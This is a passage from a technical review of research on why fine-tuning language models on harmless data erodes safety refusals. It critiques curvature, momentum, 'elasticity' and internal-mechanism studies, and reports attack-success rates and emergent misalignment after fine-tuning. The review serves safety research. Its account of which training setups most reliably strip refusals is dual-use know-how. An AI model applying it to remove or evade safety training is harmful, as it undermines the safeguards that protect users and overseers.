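LLaMA-3.2's harmfulness score went from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA training on SAMSum, and did the same after training on GSM8K. That change is far too small to count as an improvement, but it contradicts the paper's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, which is cited there as confirmation that degradation is unavoidable.

Comparisons between columns also need care because the training settings differed. The LoRA runs lasted three epochs, while the full fine-tuning runs lasted one. Qwen3 was trained with a learning rate of 0.0001, twice that used for LLaMA-3.2, which may partly explain why Qwen3 lost more safety on the harmless datasets.

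Under full fine-tuning, the harmless datasets had substantially lower Overlap Scores than the openly harmful one, while the financial and medical advice datasets scored similarly to the harmful one. The score did not separate the riskiest Alpaca examples from the harmless datasets, even though training on those examples had raised both models' harmfulness to about 3.7. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data might explain this.

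The score missed the Alpaca examples, which are the only one of the three "seemingly benign" datasets that is benign in the usual sense. The other two, bad medical advice and risky financial advice, are harmful content whatever the user's intentions. GSM8K also casts doubt on the score, because the paper groups it with the low-overlap data although fine-tuning on it raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42. The score seems better at recognising bad advice than at explaining why harmless data weakens refusals.

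The score also had no clear relationship with harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues propose two explanations but test neither. LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before training a poor guide. Or LoRA may strengthen the curvature coupling, which the score doesn't measure.

The Overlap Score is also less of a forecast than the paper suggests, because calculating it requires the weight change from a completed fine-tuning run. It doesn't require harmful test prompts. A company could use it to decide which finished models to test first, but not to judge a dataset before training on it.

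### The missing measurement of coupling

The experiments, including those in the appendices, don't measure γ for any model or track the safety loss during training. They also don't check the second part of the condition, that the task gradient starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. A high Overlap Score at the end of training could come from curvature coupling, but it could just as well come from a gradient that pointed along the sensitive directions throughout training. The evidence therefore supports the claim that safety has sharp directions more strongly than the claim that curvature turns training toward them.

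Springer and colleagues recommend that practitioners estimate γ before training, although they also say that computing the necessary curvature still takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The estimate is more realistic than that suggests, because γ requires only the Hessian's product with one vector, g_task, not the full Hessian. Researchers can estimate this product by computing the task gradient, adding a small multiple of it to the weights, and computing the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the multiplier, is approximately H_task g_task.

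In the example, the gradient at the start is (−1, 0). Moving the weights by 0.01 times this gradient changes it to (−1.01, −0.005). Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives (−1, −0.5), which is exactly H_task g_task. For a language model, the two gradients would need high numerical precision, and the estimate would still depend on how accurately the researchers had found the leading eigenvectors of F. But it would take about as much computation as the gradients Springer and colleagues had already computed.

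Wang and colleagues, who criticise earlier work for comparing models only before and after fine-tuning, come closest to measuring a time course. In their Qwen3-8B run, movement along the danger direction was fast at first and slower later. Curvature coupling predicts a slow start followed by acceleration, so this looks more like first-order overlap. The run doesn't test curvature coupling directly, however, because the danger direction may differ from the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix.

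There is stronger evidence for the other half of the theory, the formula that converts a displacement into a loss of safety. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues compared the loss predicted by ½DᵀFD with the actual loss for LLaMA-3-8B across 30 tasks and reported an R² of 0.991, where 1 would mean a perfect prediction. A comparison with the length of the update alone would make this result easier to interpret, because a longer update tends to raise both the predicted and the actual loss. The formula takes the displacement as given, so it would be equally accurate whether the weights had moved in a straight line or along a curve.

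Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for how safety erodes over a sequence of adaptations. We would expect a quadratic law if successive updates kept pushing in the same sensitive directions. The two laws don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions about how the displacement builds up.

### What momentum adds

Gradient flow follows the current gradient at every moment, but most fine-tuning doesn't. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, moves the weights along a running average of gradients. With the usual setting, each new average is nine-tenths the previous average and one-tenth the new gradient. The part carried over, called momentum, comes from gradients computed at earlier weights, so it can push the weights against the direction in which the current gradient would move them.

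Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied how this affects forgetting in three small models with roughly 135 to 600 million weights. Each model learned to classify short texts by sentiment and then news articles by topic, always answering with a single token. The researchers divided the loss on the sentiment task into confusion, which measures how badly the model distinguishes between the sentiment answers, and leakage, which measures how much probability has moved from those answers to the rest of the vocabulary.

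Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16 of them. The models usually got better at telling the old answers apart but became less likely to give any of them. A single loss figure can hide this, as in two runs where the total loss on the old task improved even though leakage rose.

The team then replayed 13 runs and added up the first-order effects of the stored and current gradients on leakage at every update. In all 13, the stored gradients increased leakage and the current gradients reduced it. In one Qwen run, the stored gradients contributed 11.2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and the current ones −2.7, while leakage rose by 10.5 nats in total. The increase came from new-task gradients at least five updates old. Gradients from the last four updates reduced leakage in 12 of the 13 replays, and gradients left over from the old task made little difference.

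In these runs, the current gradient pushed toward keeping the old answers while the model was losing them, which is hard to explain with any account that uses only the current gradient. Training without momentum might still have lost them, because it would have taken a different path, and some of the current gradient's protective effect may have come from correcting movement that momentum had caused.

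To test the effect directly, Ruscio and colleagues erased the momentum at several points in training and rescaled the next step to its original length. After 32 more updates, the old-task loss was lower on average in all six Adam runs they compared. For Pythia, leakage improved the most, and accuracy on the old task rose by 6.3 percentage points.

However, erasing the momentum also changed how much of the new task the model learned. Among Pythia models with equal loss on the new task, the benefit almost disappeared. At one level of new-task loss, the old-task loss was 0.026 nats lower with the momentum erased, and at another it was 0.004 nats higher. Much of the apparent protection may therefore have come from slower learning of the new task.

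They also looked for curvature's effect within single updates. In a regular sample of updates from Pythia and SmolLM2, 19 raised the old-task loss by more than 0.05 nats and passed their numerical checks. For 17 of these, the slope of the old-task loss accounted for most of the increase. Curvature substantially amplified the increase in the other two, which were the same update in two versions of one Pythia run. In that update, the old-task loss curved strongly upward as the model moved along the stored gradients.

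Ruscio and colleagues measured the curvature of the old-task loss, but Springer and colleagues' γ depends on the curvature of the new task's loss, so this result doesn't show that curvature matters little. The new task's curvature acts over many updates by changing where the gradient points. Once a path has turned, each further step can look like a first-order effect. In the two-weight example at t = 0.1, the task gradient already points partly along s, and the safety loss has a slope in that direction. The next small step raises the safety loss mainly through that slope, although there would have been no movement along s without curvature coupling. The 17 updates are therefore compatible with curvature coupling, but they aren't evidence for it.

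The experiments also used one-token classification answers, so they don't show how momentum affects refusals. They do suggest that a test of the fourth-power law should compare training with and without momentum. The choice of optimiser may also matter. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it uses the same optimiser as pre-training. Its explanation is that different optimisers leave a model in regions with different curvature, and an update does less damage if it fits the curvature around the model.

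### Curvature in the behaviour being forgotten

A sharp loss can also make learned behaviour fragile even when the training path doesn't turn. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this on Pythia-70M, a model with about 70 million weights. The researchers first trained the model on mixtures of pre-training and fine-tuning data, varying the share of fine-tuning data, and then trained it on pre-training data alone. At each step of this second phase, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a part due to its slope and a part due to its curvature.

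The curvature part mattered more as the share of fine-tuning data rose. The loss was also sharp specifically along the direction of the later updates, and this sharpness increased steadily with that share. Curvature could therefore erase what the model had learned even when the fine-tuning and pre-training gradients didn't conflict.

The paper presents this result as support for recent theories of forgetting driven by curvature. The result supports the part of Springer and colleagues' theory that concerns sharp directions, but the experiment doesn't measure the coupling. In the two-weight example, the result corresponds to a large λ, which makes any movement along s raise the loss sharply, and not to κ, which starts that movement. The updates in this experiment didn't have to turn toward a sharp direction, because the direction back toward pre-training was already sharp.

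## The pull back toward pre-training behaviour

Developers pre-train a model on far more text than they use to align it, often trillions of tokens compared with thousands of safety examples. Perhaps alignment shifts the model only slightly from a state that pre-training has made very stable, and further training lets it slip part of the way back. This would explain why harmless data can weaken refusals even when it has nothing to do with safety. But fine-tuning doesn't normally use the pre-training text, so only the gradient of the new task moves the weights, and any pull back toward pre-training behaviour has to come through that gradient.

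### Elasticity and data compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this pull toward pre-training behaviour elasticity. They start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, an encoder can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so training that lowers the loss also shortens the code. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and the largest dataset contributes most to the total code length.

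Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large pre-training dataset, a much smaller alignment dataset and a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the compression of each of the other two changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size, up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as compression of the pre-training data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

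The theorem describes fine-tuning poorly because it assumes that the model learns all three datasets together. Suppose refusals make up 1% of the replies to some request in the pre-training text and 99% in the alignment data. If there is a thousand times as much pre-training text as alignment data, a model that learned both together would refuse only 1.1% of the time. Real aligned models refuse reliably because they were trained on the alignment data last.

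The paper also defines normalised compression so that higher values are better, but then describes lower values as better. Under its definition, the third dataset would improve the compression of both of the others. This inconsistency doesn't affect the ratio, but the ratio shows only that alignment is easier to disturb than pre-training, not that a disturbance moves the model back toward pre-training behaviour.

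The case for elasticity therefore rests on the experiments. In the first, Ji and colleagues divided a fine-tuning dataset into three parts and saved a copy of the model after training on each. They then trained later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backward training), and vice versa. Backward training gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the two directions use different answers. If the earlier copies write more predictable answers, backward training will have a lower loss even without a pull toward pre-training behaviour.

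In the second experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe. The faster loss is unsurprising, because a model that gives unsafe answers a very low probability has a large error to correct. The lower final safety is more interesting, because it means that something in a model's history must matter besides its current safety score. If the score alone determined how fast a model lost safety, a safer model that dropped to another's score would follow the same path from there.

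The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training. This doesn't fit well with Chen and colleagues' expectation that larger models lose less because their basins are wider. But Ji and colleagues used unsafe data to undo safe training, so their results provide little evidence about whether harmless data has the same effect.

### The reversion direction

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) apply a similar idea to harmless data. They propose that large early phases of training create "dominant behavioral manifolds" and that alignment is a shallow displacement from one of them. They can't observe such a manifold directly, so they use a reference point, which they call a "witness", to stand in for it. The reversion direction points from the aligned model back toward the witness. They measure this direction in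 activations, not weights, so it describes changes in the model's internal representations.

In their main experiment, the cosine between the drift in activations and the reversion direction was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by step 20. The share of the drift's squared length that lay along the reversion direction, which is the square of the cosine, rose from 18% to 42%. A cosine this large after one update looks more like a result of first-order overlap than of curvature coupling.

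The cosine can rise even if the pull doesn't get stronger, because each update contains noise from the examples in its batch, and this noise partly cancels out over many updates while consistent movement adds up. If the updates were equal in size and everything outside the reversion direction were independent noise, the cosine would have risen from 0.43 to about 0.90 by step 20. It reached only 0.65, so the drift probably had other consistent components too.

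Poppi and Lukas compared their measurements with the cosines expected for random directions in activation space. All 24 measurements, taken across several runs and steps, exceeded the 99th percentile of this baseline. The baseline is easy to exceed, because in a layer with 4,096 activations the 99th percentile is only about 0.04 if every direction is equally likely. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes can have a cosine far above 0.04. A stricter baseline would use random directions with the same uneven spread as real activations.

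The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Poppi and Lukas blocked movement along the reversion direction. Harmfulness after 100 steps was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and performance on the new task fell little. The cosine with that direction ended at −0.21 instead of 0.65. Blocking alone would have left the cosine near zero, so the models had also moved somewhat away from the earlier stage, which may explain part of the improvement.

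Poppi and Lukas conclude that the direction helps cause early reversion in their setup, but they don't claim it is the only direction that matters for safety.

It is also unclear whether the weights move back in the same way. Activations can return without the weights doing so, because many different weight changes can shift activations by the same amount.

### The rebound term

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound from the equations of training. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In their simplest case, an answer is one token and the score of each token changes independently. Let a be the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is aligned, b the distribution when it isn't, and p the distribution in the training data. A step with learning rate η then gives

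change in S ≈ η S(1 − S) [(a − b)·p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²].

Huang and colleagues call the first term in the square brackets the driving force. It is positive when the training data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. The other two terms are the rebound force, which depends on how varied the model's own answers are. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if every aligned answer uses the same token, and 0.1 if the aligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens.

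Suppose S is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens. If the model always refuses with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it spreads its refusals evenly over ten tokens, the force is only −0.08.

For longer answers, the two forces at each pair of token positions are

driving force = (a − b)ᵀKp,

rebound force = −S(a − b)ᵀKa − (1 − S)(a − b)ᵀKb.

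Here (a − b) comes from the test prompt, while S and the distributions to the right of K come from the training prompt. The matrix K, made of products of gradients, measures how much training on one prompt changes the output for another, so it plays the same role as gradient overlap. The derivation assumes that the relative pattern of these overlaps stays fairly stable during fine-tuning.

The rebound force is part of the same gradient as the driving force. It arises because training lowers the probability of any answer that the model gives more often than the training data does. Despite its name, it has no term for pre-training behaviour. In the one-token case with no driving force, S would settle at Σbᵢ²/(Σaᵢ² + Σbᵢ²), which is 9% with a single refusal and 50% with ten, regardless of what the pre-trained model did. If the training data consisted of the model's own answers, the driving force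 would cancel the rebound exactly and S wouldn't change.

Huang and colleagues tested whether narrow refusals are easier to undo. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe responses to Qi and colleagues' harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusal sentences, answers written by another model, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful answers or on Alpaca. With either dataset, models that had learned narrower responses lost safety faster than models that started at the same safety score but had learned more varied ones.

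This supports the advice to train on varied refusals, but the Alpaca test is less neutral than it looks. The researchers had already trained every model on Alpaca before teaching it to refuse, so the later Alpaca training returned it to familiar data. They also measured safety on the same prompts they had used to teach the refusals.

### A lasting trace of earlier training

Huang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals also removes the other effects of alignment. They trained models on safe answers, then on unsafe answers until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of where it began, and then on safe answers again. Models with more safe training in the first stage relearned faster in the third, which suggests that some effects of the first stage remained. This may help explain why a few safety examples can restore refusals. The pattern also held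 for film reviews and for harmful advice.

They then looked for the trace directly by measuring how well Gemma-2-2B predicted the first-stage data after its behaviour had returned to the baseline. The table averages their three runs. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| First-stage steps | Safe answers | Positive film reviews | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | −1.38 | −2.99 | −2.33 |
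| 128 | −1.15 | −2.88 | −2.16 |
| 256 | −1.11 | −2.87 | −2.19 |
| 512 | −1.07 | −2.87 | −2.10 |
| 1,024 | −1.04 | −2.86 | −2.14 |

These are average log-probabilities per token. For safe answers, the change from −1.38 to −1.04 means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 25% to 35%. Elasticity concerns compression, which depends on this quantity, so the test is fair. Huang and colleagues consider the result compatible with elasticity, but a pull toward the pre-training distribution can't by itself explain why the trace grows with earlier training.

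Some of the gain over the starting model may come from the second stage. For example, training on negative film reviews probably makes a model better at predicting positive ones. Training a model on only the second stage would show how much of the gain this explains. The steady rise from 128 to 1,024 steps for safe answers is harder to explain this way.

### Lost alignment or new behaviour

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that such training erodes earlier alignment and lets the model's pre-alignment behaviour return. Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the instruction-trained version, and a copy of the instruction-trained version fine-tuned on insecure code. The base model and the model fine-tuned on insecure code assigned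 similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-trained model assigned it a much lower probability.

Giordani also defined an alignment direction in each layer by subtracting the base model's average activations from the instruction-trained model's. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-trained model in early layers and moved toward the base model in deeper ones. But a model can move toward the base model along one direction while moving away from it along thousands of others. The comparison also used insecure code, which the misaligned model had been trained to write.

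The result may not apply to harmless data. Giordani notes that secure code didn't cause the same broad misalignment in the original experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a simple loss of refusals and describes the cause of emergent misalignment as still contested.

### How to tell a pull from generic drift

Reversion to earlier behaviour and generic drift can both weaken refusals, but they change the model's distance from its earlier state differently. Suppose the aligned model's activations are at distance 1 from the earlier model's. If fine-tuning moves them a distance r, and c is the cosine between that movement and the direction back to the earlier model, the new distance is √(1 + r² − 2rc). For r = 0.5, the distance falls to 0.77 if c = 0.65 and rises to 1.12 if c = 0. Researchers could make the same comparison with output probabilities,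 using many prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task.

A more decisive test would compare two models with opposite histories. The first would be trained at length on unsafe answers and then briefly on safe ones, and the second the reverse. Both would then be fine-tuned on the same maths problems. If fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its longer first stage, the first model should become less safe and the second safer. Generic drift gives no reason to expect the second model to improve. Huang and colleagues found that misaligned models recover quickly, but they retrained them on correct advice, which would push them toward safety even without such a pull.

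Experiments that block the reversion direction also need a matching control, which blocks another direction containing an equal share of the drift. If blocking the reversion direction doesn't protect refusals better than the control does, the benefit may come from reducing drift in general.

The amount of drift poorly predicts at least some kinds of harm. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained four models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The harmless answers caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous ones in the LLaMA model and 65% as much in the Qwen model. But in all four models, misalignment stayed below 0.5% after harmless training and reached 7% to 26% after dangerous training. This is evidence against explaining emergent misalignment by drift alone, though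 the experiment didn't measure refusals.

Fine-tuning also doesn't move every model the same way. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it with their source models. The average model became riskier in many categories, but the variation between models was often larger than the average change. If there is a common pull, the training data can often outweigh it.

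The closest existing test is evidence against a universal pull. In *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, researchers altered the weights of five instruction-trained models to suppress refusals or shorten answers, then trained the models further on ordinary data. The altered behaviour lasted unless the new data contradicted it, whereas a universal pull should have weakened it either way. Even where the old behaviour largely returned, further training reversed less than 2% of the original weight change. However, a pull that depends on training history might not act on a direct edit in the same way, because a direct edit isn't a stage of training.

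## What changes inside the network when refusals fail

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then act on that recognition. Benign fine-tuning could damage either step. If it erases the recognition, developers have to teach the model again what counts as harmful, but a small correction might restore the model's safety if fine-tuning only weakens the link between recognition and refusal. Guo and colleagues argue that it only weakens this link, which they call "routing".

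### Refusals and knowledge after 100 examples

Guo and colleagues tested three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (as released, with 256 extra safety examples, and with about 10,000). The largest safety set paired harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. They measured the ASR on Qi and colleagues' harmful prompts before and after fully fine-tuning each version on 100 Alpaca examples. Fine-tuning ran for five epochs in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 updates.

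| Model | Extra safety examples | ASR before | ASR after 100 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 | MMLU after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
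| Qwen2.5 | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Training on 100 Dolly examples did similar damage, with ASRs between 64.5% and 79.6%. The method of safety training didn't seem to matter much either. In a Llama model that had learned to refuse from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as mild by comparison. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but less so for Llama, which lost 14 to 16. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, and the released Llama model lost nearly a third of its margin over that score. After 5,000 examples, it scored barely better than guessing.

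A fairer comparison is with knowledge that the models had also learned recently. Guo and colleagues taught separate copies to answer science questions from the SciQ dataset, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% for Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% for Qwen. Refusals were clearly more fragile than this knowledge. But the ASR can exaggerate small changes in probability, so the gap doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the parts of the network that produce refusals more than the rest.

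### Sharpness before and after fine-tuning

To find where the network had changed, Guo and colleagues estimated a Fisher matrix for safety for each weight matrix, using the gradients of 100 refusals, and another for scientific knowledge, using 100 SciQ answers. Before the extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, where the shares were 71.8% and 22.3%. The number of important directions differed less, with 8 for safety and 11 for science by one common rule of thumb.

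Safety training on the 10,000 examples then lowered the largest safety eigenvalue roughly 100-fold in most layers, which means the safety loss became much flatter. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the middle layers became flatter still, but the last few layers sharpened. The biggest increase was 11.2-fold, in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix through which a layer adds part of its result to the model's running state. The corresponding increase for science was 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns recognition of harm into refusal.

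The measurements have a weakness, because the 100 refusals came from the same dataset the researchers used for the safety training. A Fisher matrix computed from fixed answers shrinks automatically as a model gets better at predicting those answers. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses with probability p. The derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds of refusing is 1 − p, so the Fisher value computed from fixed refusals is (1 − p)². The definition requires answers sampled from the model itself, which would give p(1 − p).

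| Probability of refusing | From reference refusals | From the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.048 |
| 83.3% | 0.028 | 0.139 |

Raising the probability of refusal from 50% to 95% makes the first measure 100 times smaller but the second only about five times smaller. If the probability then falls to 83.3%, the first measure rises elevenfold. Much of the flattening and sharpening could therefore be a by-product of refusals becoming more likely and then less likely. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since a change in the output probabilities alone would tend to move every layer the same way, and the middle layers kept flattening while the last ones sharpened.

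The other difficulty is that Guo and colleagues measured the sharpness after refusals had failed. If sharpening causes the failure, it should come first, and a run of 25 updates is short enough to check this at every step.

### Flat or sharp

Springer and colleagues describe aligned models as sharp for safety, and their Alignment Instability Condition depends on that sharpness, whereas Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes a model flat. The two groups' measurements are easier to reconcile than their descriptions.

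Springer and colleagues measured how steeply the eigenvalues drop, which depends on their proportions, not their size. Eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 1 have the same proportions as eigenvalues of 1, 0.01 and 0.01, although the second set is a hundred times flatter. The researchers also didn't compare the aligned models with their versions before alignment, so their data can't show whether alignment sharpened or flattened the loss landscape. The two papers use "aligned" to mean different things. Springer and colleagues used instruction-trained models as released. These correspond to the baseline in Guo and colleagues' work, which was sharper than the version with 10,000 extra safety examples.

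The theory is harder to defend. If safety curvature really fell a hundredfold, then under the formula ½DᵀFD the same weight change should do a hundredth of the damage. Yet fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the ASR of the flattened Llama model to 59.6%, not far below the 75.4% of the released one. The reference refusals may have made the model look flatter than it was, or 25 updates may have been enough to move the weights outside the region where the formula holds. In either case, a low sharpness reading on an aligned model does not guarantee that its refusals will survive fine-tuning.

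### Training methods that should limit sharpening

Guo and colleagues tested their account with LoRA and adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), two methods they expected to limit sharpening near the output. ASAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the task loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training toward regions where the task loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. The table gives the ASR after training on Alpaca.

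| Model and extra safety examples | Full, 100 | ASAM, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | ASAM, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, none | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 256 | 85.7% | 77.6% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |
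| Qwen2.5, 256 | 72.4% | 18.7% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 52.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 | 67.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 34.2% | 16.7% |

At 100 examples, LoRA kept the ASR 49 to 73 points below that of full fine-tuning. At 5,000 examples, the gap shrank to 16–49 points. ASAM lost most of its benefit on Qwen and had never helped much on Llama. Guo and colleagues infer that sharpening near the output explains the early collapse, and that with more data the accumulated drift becomes too large for either method to counter.

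The pattern fits the paper's account, but it also fits others. ASAM flattens the task loss, and a region where the Alpaca loss is flat may still be steep for refusals. LoRA may work only because it changes the model less. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama model scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA preserved general capability as well as safety. A more direct test would compare the last layer's safety sharpness after each kind of training, in models that had learned the new task equally well.

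Accumulated drift also doesn't explain the results for full fine-tuning, where the ASR was lower after 5,000 examples than after 100 in five of the six models. The longer training may have made the models worse at writing harmful answers, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo after five epochs of Alpaca.

### The refusal signal, layer by layer

Sharpness is a property of the loss, so it shows only indirectly what a model computes when it reads a harmful request. Guo and colleagues examined that computation with a logit lens. A language model ends with a matrix that turns the last layer's output into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the outputs of earlier layers to show which first word of the response scores highest at each stage. They took the highest score among tokens that typically open a refusal and subtracted the highest score among tokens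 that open a compliant answer. If this margin is positive, refusal is ahead.

In the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but it never exceeded the compliance score, which rose earlier and higher. This suggests that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it. The evidence would be stronger if the refusal score rose less on harmless prompts. If it rises just as much there, the rise is a general pattern in the late layers and has little to do with recognising harm.

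Guo and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies part of one model's internal state into another. They ran the fine-tuned model on a harmful prompt, replaced its state after a chosen layer with the aligned model's state on the same prompt, and ran the remaining layers. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the difference in margin between the two models. For example, if the margin were −4 in the fine-tuned model and 6 in the aligned one, this patch would raise the fine-tuned model's margin to 5.69. Patching from the fine-tuned model into the aligned one made the aligned model's margin negative.

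The 96.9% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because only a rescaling step and the final matrix follow the last layer, so copying that layer's output nearly copies the answer. If the two models shared those last parts, the figure would be exactly 100%. The results from earlier layers matter more. Patches there restored less, and the effect grew with depth, which points to late layers as the source of much of the damage. But each patch covered only the position where the answer begins, so later layers could still read the fine-tuned model's states at the other positions. Swapping the late layers' weights would be a stronger test.

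### Recognition without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found signals of harmfulness and refusal at different points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful instructions grouped together whether or not it went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that follow the instruction, the representations grouped by whether the model refused.

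Zhao and colleagues' best evidence comes from a test in which they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Pushing the model's activations along the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly" for harmless instructions, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". They also report that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. Fine-tuning on harmless data would presumably change it even less.

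In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis after benign fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B. On harmful prompts, the model's activations moved a long way toward compliance from the middle layers onward, but only slightly along the direction that separates harmless from harmful prompts. The two kinds of prompt also remained clearly separable. This is the right experiment for the question, but the test is easy because requests about crime differ from Alpaca instructions in vocabulary and subject, so a model could keep them apart without recognising harm. Closely matched pairs, such as how to kill a computer process and how to kill a neighbour, would be harder to separate by topic.

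Fine-tuning on harmless data also seems to restore the model's access to an ability it already had, that of generating harmful content. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pruned weights used for generating harmful content before fine-tuning the models. After LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.036 with pruning and 0.300 without it. Pruning gave larger models less protection, and the scores for Qwen2.5-32B were 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without it.

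*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) treats harmful and benign fine-tuning as causing the same shift, from refusing to complying, with different data. The researchers reworded harmless instructions until an aligned model tended to refuse them, then trained the model on the original helpful answers. The model became more likely to answer harmful requests, but only if the helpful answers differed enough from its initial refusals and it couldn't fit them with a narrow, superficial rule.

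Refusals can weaken even when no weights change. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models with their step-by-step "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-weight model. Both modes used the same weights, so turning on thinking could not have erased whatever they store about harm.

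### When the separation itself collapses

Guard classifiers may be an exception. These are language models trained to flag harmful prompts before another model sees them. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples with LoRA and compared their internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The separation score below is the distance between the centres of the two groups divided by their combined spread. (The paper calls it a Fisher score, but it has nothing to do with the Fisher information matrix.)

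| Guard model | Refusal rate, before → after | Separation score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 |

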